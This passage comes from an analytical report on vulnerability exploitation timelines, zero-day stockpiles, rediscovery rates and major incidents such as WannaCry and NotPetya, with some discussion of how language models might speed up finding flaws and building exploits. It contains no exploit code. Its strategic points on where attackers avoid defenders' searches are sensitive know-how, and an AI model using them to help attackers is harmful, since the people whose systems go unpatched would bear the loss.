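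A flaw exploited on or before the day its CVE entry is published is not necessarily a zero-day. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, Garrity said that attackers exploited some flaws after the software's maker had described them in a public advisory but before the CVE entry came out.

### Late cases that nobody has seen yet

Recent flaws look as if attackers exploited them faster because the data can't yet include later first attempts, a problem called right-censoring. The Cyentia Institute measured the time from publication to the first exploitation attempt recorded by a sensor for 13,807 exploited flaws. Sensors had recorded an attempt against 8% of them before publication, about 11% by the end of the first week, 40% within a month and 70% within a year. For 7%, the first attempt came more than three years after publication.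 Most of the flaws targeted before publication had already been discussed in public under a reserved CVE number, and few were zero-days.

Suppose 1,000 flaws are published on the same day and attackers eventually exploit all of them on this schedule. After one month, an observer has seen 400 exploited, all necessarily within a month of publication. The table shows what the observer would report at different times, assuming the cases are evenly spread between the known points of the curve.

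| Time since publication | Cases seen | Share before publication | Median time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 400 | 20% | 14 days |
| One year | 700 | 11% | 26 days |
| Three years | 930 | 9% | 103 days |
| All cases seen | 1,000 | 8% | 142 days |

The median time to exploitation is ten times longer when measured at the end of the period than after the first month, although the flaws and the attackers are the same. A chart that compares old flaws with recent ones will therefore show a steep acceleration even if attackers have not become faster. Cyentia's curve also has some of this bias, because its data include flaws that were only months old.

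Mandiant's latest estimate, for 2025, probably has the same problem. The company published it within months of the year's end, when attackers had had little time to exploit flaws disclosed in the autumn. VulnCheck's 31-day count avoids this problem.

### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock groups exploited flaws by the year in their CVE identifiers. It takes each flaw's publication date from the US National Vulnerability Database and its exploitation date from CISA's or VulnCheck's list. Zero Day Clock publishes five rules for cleaning the data:

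- It discards exploitation dates before 2010, which are usually database defaults.
- It drops flaws whose exploitation apparently began more than 180 days before publication.
- It assigns each flaw to the year in its identifier, even if publication came later.
- It records a time of zero when both dates fall on the same day and the exploitation date has no time of day.
- It leaves out identifiers from before 2018.

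None of these rules adjusts for how long each year's flaws have been public. The resulting median falls from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2022, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. The median for 2026 is also zero, but that group had only 44 flaws at the site's last audit, on 11 May 2026. The oldest had been public for about four months, so none could have a longer delay than that.

Right-censoring alone is too small an effect to explain the drop from 771 days to zero. The figures for the early years are also biased, because few organizations kept lists of exploited flaws at the time. CISA's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021, so a flaw published in mid-2018 could not have a CISA date until more than three years later, no matter when the attacks began. For flaws published before 2022, the Clock fills some gaps with dates from VulnCheck's collection of exploit code. In those cases, it measures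 the time until someone published an exploit, which may be long before or after the first attack.

The Clock reports that 54% of the 2025 flaws were exploited on or before publication day, while VulnCheck reports 28.9%, but the two figures probably describe much the same flaws. The Clock's share is about 261 of 483 flaws, and VulnCheck's is about 256 of 884. VulnCheck's larger total includes 462 flaws with older identifiers. If a similar number of additional 2025 flaws are exploited later, the Clock's share will fall to about 28%.

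The site also projects the trend into the future. An earlier methodology page of the Zero Day Clock fits an exponential curve to the yearly medians:

TTE(year) = a × e<sup>−b(year − 2018)</sup>

TTE is the time to exploit, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. A curve of this kind through the medians for 2018 and 2024 falls by a factor of about 3.4 each year and reaches five minutes in 2028. *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post by Jericho that criticizes the project, reports that the site projected one minute for 2028. Many of the exploitation dates are recorded only to the day, so they cannot support a forecast in minutes. The site's audit checks that the curve fits the medians closely, but a close fit does not support the forecast if the medians for different years are not comparable.

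Jericho is the pen name of Brian Martin, who works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with VulnCheck's. He argues that the trend comes mostly from skewed data, but concedes that this is hard to prove without the project's raw data. One objection is that a CVE entry can be published long after the vulnerability was disclosed, which makes ordinary N-days look like zero-days. The Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB listed 89. Charrier and colleagues counted 78, which is much closer to VulnDB's figure and supports the objection.

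Jericho also found that the site defined the interval in two ways, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with the availability of an exploit. The May 2026 version of the Clock's guide uses confirmed exploitation as its only test for including a flaw. It doesn't mention Jericho's earlier post, and it still treats the date of the CVE entry as the date of disclosure. Jericho writes that language models could make a difference if they greatly shorten the time it takes to write complex exploits.

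### What the dates in public records mean

In a November 2026 study, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined the dates of events such as disclosure, the first fix and the first attack for 3,758 exploited flaws. They dated each event by the earliest evidence of it and kept a link to the supporting record.

The study found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws but a dated fix for only 590, or 15.7%. Many records name the version that contains the fix without giving its release date. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of the 590 dates. No record showed when anyone first told the software's maker about the flaw.

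Nearly every flaw had an exploitation date, but 64% of those dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 23% came from a honeypot or similar system that had detected an attempt itself. Catalogues also add flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on its catalogue's first day, and on one day in October 2023 another catalogue added 324 from the Shadowserver Foundation's past records. In total, 1,041 exploitation dates fell on days like these. They show only when somebody filled a catalogue or copied it into the database, which was after the attacks had started, often by years.

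Of the 590 flaws with dates for both evidence of a fix and evidence of exploitation, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 because of bulk listings. For another 89, the two dates were the same, so the order was unclear. Evidence of a fix came first for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days. Evidence of exploitation came first for the remaining 59, by a median of 7.6 days. The gap was at most a week for 27 of those 59 and more than 90 days for three.

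The 7.6 days are an unreliable measure of how long attackers had before a fix existed. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the exploitation date is the date a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack and make the interval too short. For 42, the fix date is Red Hat's, which can be months after the original developer's and make the interval too long. Nobody knows which error is larger. The sample is also a small and unusual part of the 3,758, since it leaves out nearly every software maker except Red Hat and Microsoft.

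The results were very sensitive to mistakes in the data. When the researchers stopped counting published exploit code as exploitation, the median gap between exploitation and a later fix fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. One catalogue had copied the CVE publication time into 375 of its listing dates. If the researchers had accepted those dates, they would have counted 157 flaws as exploited before disclosure instead of 69.

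Those 69 flaws are about 3% of the cases where the order of disclosure and exploitation is clear, whereas 70% of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days. Mandiant's analysts investigate serious intrusions, where zero-days are common. In the public records, a zero-day looks like an N-day if a catalogue lists it a month after disclosure. Conversely, a late CVE entry makes an N-day look like a zero-day, as in the Zero Day Clock.

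Figures for the publication of exploit code vary just as widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public proof of concept, while Householder's 2020 study, which they cite, found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data cover only exploited flaws and miss code that first appeared outside the sources they track. Householder's mean is much higher than the median because most exploit code appears almost at once and a minority appears years later.

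### The age of the flaws under attack

Time to exploit covers only the first use of a flaw, and attackers keep using many flaws for years. Of the Cyentia Institute's 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation, only about 6% involved flaws less than a year old, while 38% involved flaws more than ten years old.

These percentages count attempts and are weak evidence about damage. Still, attackers already have exploits for the old flaws, and those exploits stay useful because some owners never install the fix. AI that writes exploits faster would change little for that 38%. It could matter much more for new flaws, where an exploit that is ready sooner reaches more systems before their owners install the fix.

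### Evidence of a real acceleration

The best evidence that attackers became faster comes from 2020 to 2023. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, studied 50 notable flaws from 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% of them within a week of disclosure. Its comparisons with earlier years imply about 50% for 2021 and 30% for 2020. Quick exploitation helps make a flaw notable, so these shares are higher than for exploited flaws in general. The rise is more informative than the shares themselves, if Rapid7 chose its flaws similarly each year.

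Mandiant's samples suggest that N-day exploitation also sped up between 2021–22 and 2023. Given both sources, the acceleration is probably real, at least for prominent flaws. Much of it came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so language models cannot have started it. Charrier and colleagues point to better organization among attackers. They describe Chinese state-linked groups that seem to develop exploits faster and pass them to other groups, which then use them closer to the date of disclosure.

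The evidence on whether exploitation sped up between 2024 and mid-2026 is mixed. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days was almost the same in the first half of each year. But Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. It also found a shorter median time from publication to CISA's listing, though that partly depends on how fast CISA works. Even if attackers sped up in 2025, AI was probably not the main reason. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches "were the direct result of AI".

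If AI were mainly helping attackers discover flaws, the number of zero-days should rise. Google's yearly count stayed between 60 and 100 from 2021 to 2025, and the share of flaws that VulnCheck recorded as exploited on or before the day of publication fell in early 2026. Neither figure includes zero-days that nobody has detected.

If AI helps attackers build exploits, the effect should be clearest for flaws that are hard to exploit. Help Net Security describes two cases from 2023. Attackers exploited a simple login flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, soon after an exploit became available. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, despite public exploits and wide attention, because they had to get past several layers of protection. AI could remove much of the delay in cases like Fortinet's, but none of the published series separates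 easy flaws from hard ones. Google attributes the rise in exploitation in the first eight months of 2026 to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, which would be consistent with AI shortening that delay.

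## Flaws that attackers hold in secret

The counts and dates so far cover only disclosed flaws. An attacker who keeps a flaw secret leaves no CVE entry, and defenders may not learn of it for years. AI help with finding flaws would benefit attackers most directly here, because a secret flaw works even against an organization that installs every fix on the day it comes out. The evidence is thin because people who hold secret flaws rarely share records of them.

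### One group's stockpile

One private research group let two researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, study 207 of its zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports the results and calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a rough guide to what a capable state might hold. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended in March 2016.

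On average, a flaw stayed secret for an estimated 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Because many of the flaws were still secret, Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which accounts for lifetimes that haven't ended, as when patients outlive a medical study. They had the dates they needed for only 127 exploits. They also looked for traits that might predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or the kind of software. They found no clear predictor, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

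Researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw worth exploiting. About 71% of exploits took a month or less, and 10% took more than 90 days. The median may be slightly too high, because when the records gave only the month of discovery, Ablon and Bogart counted from the first of that month.

Twenty-two days of development is less than 1% of an exploit's 6.9-year life, so AI that cut the work to a single day would barely lengthen the time in which a group like BUSBY could use the exploit. It might help more by freeing skilled staff, or by making it worthwhile to exploit flaws that the group had set aside. But according to Ablon and Bogart, exploit developers generally saw finding a new flaw as the more expensive step, so AI would probably help this kind of attacker more by finding flaws than by turning them into exploits. The opposite may be true of N-days,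 because a three-week delay gives careful owners time to install the fix.

Nobody outside the project can check these results, because the source is anonymous and the records are private. BUSBY also had an interest in the outcome, because a group that supplies governments with secret flaws benefits if policymakers believe others rarely find the same ones. That belief weakens the case for reporting the flaws to software makers. The 207 exploits leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. If most of those were still secret, the true average life would be longer than 6.9 years.

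Other weaknesses in the data could make the estimate too long. Three analysts each spent 30 to 45 minutes searching online for a flaw to decide whether it had become public. They could have missed a flaw that someone described in an obscure place or that the maker fixed without announcing it. In most cases, they did not have permission to test the exploit on the latest version of the product.

### How often a second party finds the same flaw

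A secret flaw loses much of its value when someone else finds and reports it. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year. The figure is under 1% for 90 days and 40% for the full 14 years their data covers.

The yearly rate is hard to reconcile with the survival estimates. If a quarter of the flaws become public within 18 months, roughly 17% should do so in the first year, three times the quoted rate. The method of calculation probably explains much of the difference. Ablon's conference slides, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, describe splitting the 14 years into one-year intervals, finding the share of the stockpile that became public in each, and taking the median. The median does not reflect how high the share was in the worst years. Flaws that BUSBY found late in a year also had little time to become public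 before the year ended.

Public bug reports show a higher rate of independent rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, only two of 57 flaws had a second finder.

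An earlier version of the study gave rates of 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. Removing these cases and making some other changes to the data lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

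Even after the correction, the two studies differ widely over short periods. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a second party found at least 6% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws in that time. RAND's figure is under 1% in 90 days. Herr and colleagues stopped counting when the maker published a fix, so their rates leave out anyone who would have found the flaw later.

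The most likely reason for the gap is that the two studies cover different searchers. Many people hunt for flaws in Chrome and Android, often for rewards and with similar tools, and Google's own staff and testing systems count as a second finder. BUSBY's researchers may have looked where fewer people were searching. Ablon and Bogart point out that automatic testing and manual analysis often find different flaws. The public data also include only flaws that someone found and chose to report, which are probably easier to find than average.

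Neither study measures how often two attackers hold the same secret. RAND used public discoveries as a stand-in for what a rival state might find, which Ablon and Bogart admit is a "weak assumption". A more direct comparison comes from the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group that published exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues report that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in someone else's attacks. With only five cases, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 70%, despite the observed 20%.

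### Zero-days caught in use

Attackers who use a secret flaw leave traces that researchers can sometimes find later. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) searched records of the files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether those files had appeared before the flaws became public. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody had previously known of any zero-day attack.

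The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, much less than RAND's 6.9 years. RAND's figure includes time when an exploit sat unused, whereas every attack gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw. The method behind the 312-day average also can't detect flaws that have never become public, so the average leaves out the flaws kept secret longest.

After disclosure, the number of attacks using a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. If the daily rate rose by that full amount and was steady before and after, there would be about 320 times as many attacks in one day after disclosure as in the 312 days before it. The damage may rise much less, since many of the later attacks hit computers that already have the fix. But the pattern suggests that the holders of zero-days mostly attack a few chosen targets, and that widespread attacks start once the flaw is public.

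For Google's yearly counts of zero-days found in use, Charrier and colleagues also report how many were in phones and how many Google linked to two kinds of attacker:

| Year | Zero-days found in use | In phones | Chinese state-linked groups | Criminals seeking money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 17 | 12 | 10 |
| 2024 | 78 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 15 | at least 10 | 9 |

The totals can rise as older cases come to light. Google first counted 75 exploited zero-days for 2024, according to VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*. Some attacks need several flaws, so the number of flaws can rise without more attacks. In 2025 researchers found phone exploits that combined three or more flaws, which contributed to that year's higher count of phone flaws.

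The counts certainly miss some cases. Google found 14 zero-days in 2025 in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, and thinks the true number is higher because most of these devices cannot run software that detects intruders. If defenders now miss 11 in 18 zero-days, the share Bilge and Dumitras found, the 90 counted in 2025 would imply a total of about 230. Detection has changed a lot since 2012, so this only illustrates how far off the counts might be.

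Skilled groups have had a supply of zero-days for years. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. In 2025, for the first time, Google linked more zero-days to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Better ways of finding flaws might add little for attackers who can already buy the ones they need.

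Criminals have used far fewer zero-days, and their behaviour could change more if zero-days become easier to find. They sometimes use one against many victims. From at least August 2025, attackers exploited a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations, weeks before Oracle released a fix. Executives at many organizations then received emails demanding money. Nearly half of the zero-days Google counted in 2025 (43 of 90) were in products for businesses and other organizations, where one exploit can give attackers access to many networks.

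In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). However, according to Greig, Google's researchers had seen no surge in zero-days by the end of August and suggested that attackers may find it easier to use AI to compare software versions and build exploits for N-days than to look for new flaws.

### When both sides search harder

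Searching for flaws has long required scarce skilled labour, so attackers and defenders have each examined only a small part of the world's software. AI could let both search much more of it. The effect on attackers depends on what share of the flaws each side finds, because defenders can fix the ones they find.

Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 serious flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, defenders find a share d, and the two searches are independent. The number of flaws that only attackers know about is then

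1,000 × a × (1 − d)

If each side finds 5%, attackers have 50 flaws, and defenders have also found two or three of those by chance. That leaves attackers with about 48 that nobody will fix. The table gives the results when both sides find the same share.

| Share each side finds | Attackers find | Both find | Attackers alone know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
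| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so almost everything attackers find stays useful to them. Their advantage shrinks once both sides find most of the flaws, because defenders then know about most of what attackers have found. Equal help from AI can therefore hurt defenders at first and help them later. The number of flaws known only to attackers grows until each side finds half of the flaws, and it returns to its starting level only when each side finds 95%.

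Small improvements by attackers also matter more when both sides find few flaws, and small improvements by defenders matter more when both find many. When each side finds 5% of the flaws, one extra percentage point for attackers gives them 9.5 more flaws that only they know about, while one extra point for defenders removes only half a flaw. When each side finds 90%, an extra point for attackers adds one flaw, and an extra point for defenders removes nine.

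Before AI, attackers and defenders probably each found only a small share of all flaws. If the two sides search independently, the share of a secret stockpile that defenders find should equal the share of all flaws that they find. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year would put defenders close to the top row of the table, and the 12.7% from public bug reports would put them slightly lower. If both sides started at 6% and AI doubled their shares to 12%, the number of flaws known only to attackers would grow from about 56 to 106. Defenders find more over longer periods, as RAND's 40% over 14 years suggests, but programmers also add new flaws.

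### Testing the assumptions

The two searches may not be independent if both sides use the same AI models. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email thread about when to make flaws public, Greg KH (2026) wrote that separate groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within days of each other. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen duplicate reports from groups that use language models. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had received more than one report. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

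A third is much higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, although it is one developer's rough estimate for one program. More overlap favours defenders. If each side found 5% of all flaws, but defenders found a third of the ones attackers had, attackers would keep about 33 exclusive flaws instead of 48.

However, all these duplicates come from people who report what they find. Attackers can avoid overlap by searching where defenders rarely look, such as in obscure products or software without public source code. Overlap makes it more dangerous for defenders to keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, because an attacker with the same tools may find it in the meantime. A second honest finder can also cause a flaw to be published too early, as in the Linux case that iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes.

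Unequal access to AI could matter more than overlap. If defenders come to find 50% of flaws while attackers still find 5%, attackers alone know of 25 flaws. If attackers reach 50% first, that number is 475. Giving defenders early access to the best models is therefore valuable, provided that software makers can keep up with the reports. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to a model, produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published CVEs by mid-2026, according to Garrity.

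Access to source code also matters, because defenders usually have it for their own products, while attackers often have to work from the finished program. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-linked attackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Attackers with stolen code and a capable model could search a product about as thoroughly as its maker can.

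The number of flaws that can be found also grows. Programmers add flaws when they write new code, and a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Suppose attackers and defenders have each independently found 90% of the original 1,000 flaws, leaving 90 that only attackers know about. If a new model makes another 1,000 findable and each side independently finds half of them, attackers gain 250 more that defenders don't know about. Defenders can avoid this cycle for new code if they use AI to check it before releasing it to customers.

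Nobody knows how many flaws exist in total. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, argue that whether finding and fixing flaws one at a time is worthwhile depends on this number. Removing one flaw is real progress if a program has six, but not if it has 6,000. The low overlap in RAND's data does not settle the question because, as Ablon notes, it could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find.

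The calculation also assumes that a flaw disappears once defenders find it, which is true only for systems that install the fix. Suppose an organization is missing 30% of the available fixes and attackers can build exploits for any published flaw. If each side finds 90% of the 1,000 flaws, attackers can use 90 secret flaws and 270 that the organization has not fixed, for a total of 360. If each side finds 5%, the total is about 62. If both sides find every flaw, attackers have no secret flaws but can still use the 300 that the organization has not fixed.

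Under these conditions, the number of N-days grows as defenders get better at finding flaws, and attackers must weaponize an N-day before they can use it. Bagnall argues that because language models make weaponizing flaws easier, it has become more important for everyone to release fixes at the same time. That does not help people whose products no longer receive updates. Ablon and Bogart call the flaws in such products "immortal". When a researcher publishes one, attackers learn about it and users get no fix.

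## Case reports of the flaws behind the largest losses

The two costliest cyber catastrophes since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both spread using an exploit that the Shadow Brokers had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Court records, audits and company accounts describe the two attacks in enough detail to show what had constrained the attackers. Four other well-known flaws are useful for comparison because three of them led to no catastrophic loss on record.

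### WannaCry

The exploit, EternalBlue, attacks the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The NSA used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) lists the flaw among the leaked ones that nobody else had found.

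Around January 2017, someone warned Microsoft that a thief had the exploit and was about to publish it, according to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017). The later dates come from an FBI affidavit, released by the US Department of Justice, that blames a North Korean group for WannaCry.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days before WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
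| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows | 59 |
| 15 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 27 |
| 9 May | The security company RiskSense publishes source code for a rebuilt version | 3 |
| 12 May | WannaCry starts to spread | 0 |

The same group had released two earlier versions of WannaCry, one in February and one in March and April. These locked files in nearly the same way but reached relatively few victims, because they relied on stolen passwords to spread and could do so only inside a network the attackers had already entered. The May version added EternalBlue. It tried every address on the victim's local network, then random addresses across the internet, and used the exploit to infect any vulnerable machine that answered. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).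 Since little else had changed, the exploit accounts for nearly all the difference in the number of victims.

The group seems to have known about the flaw for weeks before it could use it. emptywheel's *In media res* quotes a passage of the affidavit describing how someone at a North Korean address visited the Microsoft site that carried the notice of the fix on numerous days from 23 March. The group also followed researchers' attempts to rebuild the leaked exploit. Analysts at BAE Systems later concluded that WannaCry probably contained some of RiskSense's code. The attackers had the ransomware, the will to use it and a publicly known flaw, and they struck three days after somebody else published source code they could copy, so building the exploit was the step that had held them back.

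In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) cite the 59 days between the March fix and WannaCry as an example of how long attackers used to need to turn a fix into an exploit. They work for Anthropic, which sells AI models. The example fits badly because the NSA had built EternalBlue years earlier, so the group behind WannaCry did not have to work backwards from the fix. The 59 days mostly reflect the wait for a leak and for RiskSense's code. The case still supports their broader claim that a shortage of exploit-building skill held attackers back. With a tool that could build the exploit from the fix, the group might have attacked weeks earlier, when fewer organizations had installed the fix.

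Many Windows users had still not installed the fix by May. Every infected organization in England's National Health Service (NHS) was running either Windows without the fix or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a fix was available. The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April. Before the attack, it had also inspected 88 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

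WannaCry could have done more damage if a researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the first evening. This was a web address, and the program stopped locking machines once it could reach that address. The attack still disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

Nobody has measured the worldwide loss from WannaCry. Johansmeyer uses Cyence's estimate of $4 billion ($5.2 billion in 2025 dollars), citing a CBS News report published four days after the attack began. The UK health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, including about £72 million for computer support in the two months after the attack, according to TechRadar's *WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92m* (2018). The department said this was also an estimate, because collecting data on the actual costs would have been too expensive.

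### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017, 105 days after the fix. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for taxes, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. The malware looked like ransomware, but its makers kept no record of the keys that would unlock the files.

According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), NotPetya used the EternalBlue exploit to enter unpatched machines, then collected passwords from their memory with a tool called Mimikatz and used those passwords to enter patched machines. One unpatched computer could therefore expose an otherwise patched network. NotPetya spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

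The study also provides the best evidence on cost. Eight large listed companies reported losses totaling $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The researchers conservatively estimate that these companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits, so counting only the direct victims' losses would leave out four fifths of the total. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

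The total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House's estimate of $10 billion, which Johansmeyer adopts. But Crosignani and colleagues left out hospitals, government agencies, and companies in Ukraine and Russia. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If that meant 80% of the financial loss, the worldwide total would be about $45 billion. CCDCOE gives 80% as Ukraine's share of affected systems, which is more plausible, since an infected office computer in Kyiv costs much less than a closed port.

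Other estimates of NotPetya's cost include a RAND study's range of $3 billion to $57 billion, but Johansmeyer discards both ends as outliers. The remaining estimates run from $8 billion to $10 billion, and the $8 billion figure comes from an off-the-cuff remark Johansmeyer made at a conference.

The leak saved the Russian attackers the work of building an exploit, but a state agency could probably have built or bought another. The attackers could also spread through a network with stolen passwords. Few other attackers had both control of a program that reached most companies in a country and the will to destroy data indiscriminately.

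The NSA held EternalBlue for years without causing any known catastrophe, but two catastrophes followed within 73 days of the leak. The damage an exploit does depends heavily on who has it. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, attributes about $40 billion of losses over 26 years to states, roughly a ninth of the total on the list, although states have some of the best stocks of secret flaws. AI that gives such exploits to reckless groups could therefore raise the risk more than AI that adds to an intelligence agency's supply.

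### BlueKeep, the worm that never came

In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-access feature of older versions of Windows. Like the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, it let an attacker take over a machine without a password or any action by the user. About 950,000 vulnerable machines were directly reachable from the internet, according to PortSwigger's *Exploits (may) be coming*. Two weeks after the fix, Microsoft (2019) urged customers not to relax, pointing out that WannaCry had struck well after the flaw it used was fixed.

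Eleven weeks after the fix, there was still no public exploit. David Aitel, whose company had just added a private one to a security-testing product, said that writing one was "not trivial", according to Dark Reading's *BlueKeep Exploits Appear as Security Firms Continue to Worry About Cyberattack*. A public exploit appeared on 6 September in Metasploit, a widely used testing toolkit. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) confirmed that attackers began using that code on a large scale around 2 November. The attacks crashed many of the machines they hit and did not spread by themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ignore BlueKeep's Damp Squib, People Must Patch Faster*.

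A BlueKeep worm would have had enough targets. ITPro's *First mass BlueKeep exploitation spotted in the wild* reported that more than 724,000 systems were still exposed in November, which is over three times as many as WannaCry had infected. The quality of the exploit better explains why no worm appeared. A worm can spread only from machines that keep running, and attackers had no equivalent of the NSA's finished tool.

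Motive probably mattered too. Attackers took 57 days to use the Metasploit code on a large scale, whereas WannaCry came three days after RiskSense's code. Skilled attackers could have improved the public code, and Kopriva (2019) wrote in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact* that almost everyone in the field expected a worm. But WannaCry had brought its makers worldwide attention, and a criminal who wants money may do better with quieter attacks.

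BlueKeep is the clearest case in this section of damage being limited because reliable exploits were scarce. AI that could write a reliable exploit within days of the fix would have removed that obstacle, though attackers might still have lacked a motive.

### MOVEit, ToolShell and Log4Shell

In 2023, the criminal group Clop used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organizations. The exploit did not spread by itself, but a single flaw gave the group access to confidential files at every customer with an exposed server. The hard steps were finding the flaw and choosing a product that held so much valuable data.

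Estimates of the MOVEit loss vary more than tenfold. Two widely quoted estimates, $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion, multiply the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165 each. By this method, the reinsurer Wilton Re would have lost $198 million, nearly 80% of its life and health premiums for 2022. Johansmeyer finds this unrealistic and instead asked several insurers, who put insured losses at about $700 million and agreed that the total was below $1 billion. The catalogue lists the loss at $1 billion. In The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer adds that insurers' clients reported little loss beyond what their policies covered. Those reports would not include losses to victims without insurance or to the people whose data Clop stole.

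Attackers used ToolShell, an exploit for Microsoft's SharePoint document server, before and after the fix in July 2025. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found at least two groups using it as a zero-day and three more using it after the fix. One of the groups used it to install ransomware. Finding the flaw was the hard part for the earliest groups, but later groups could learn from the fix and from attacks already under way, so they mainly had to act before SharePoint's users installed the fix.

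Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. It had been in the code for years when researchers disclosed it in December 2021. An attacker only had to get a program to log a short line of text, which made the program fetch and run the attacker's code. Finding the flaw was the hard part, since almost anyone could exploit it afterwards. Attackers tried it all over the internet, but Johansmeyer's list does not include it. One possible reason is that many groups used it in separate attacks and nobody added up the losses. A list of single events can miss a flaw that causes a large total loss through many small attacks.

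| Case | Scarcest step | Main evidence | Listed loss (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Building the exploit | Attack came three days after usable source code | $5.2 billion |
| NotPetya | Will and means to use it at scale | State attacker, entry through tax software | $13 billion |
| BlueKeep | Building a reliable exploit | Late public exploit that crashed its targets | None |
| MOVEit | Finding the flaw, choosing the product | One group attacked many customers before the fix | $1 billion |
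| ToolShell | Finding the flaw, for the first users | Three more groups joined after the fix | None |
| Log4Shell | Finding the flaw | Exploit was a short line of text | None |

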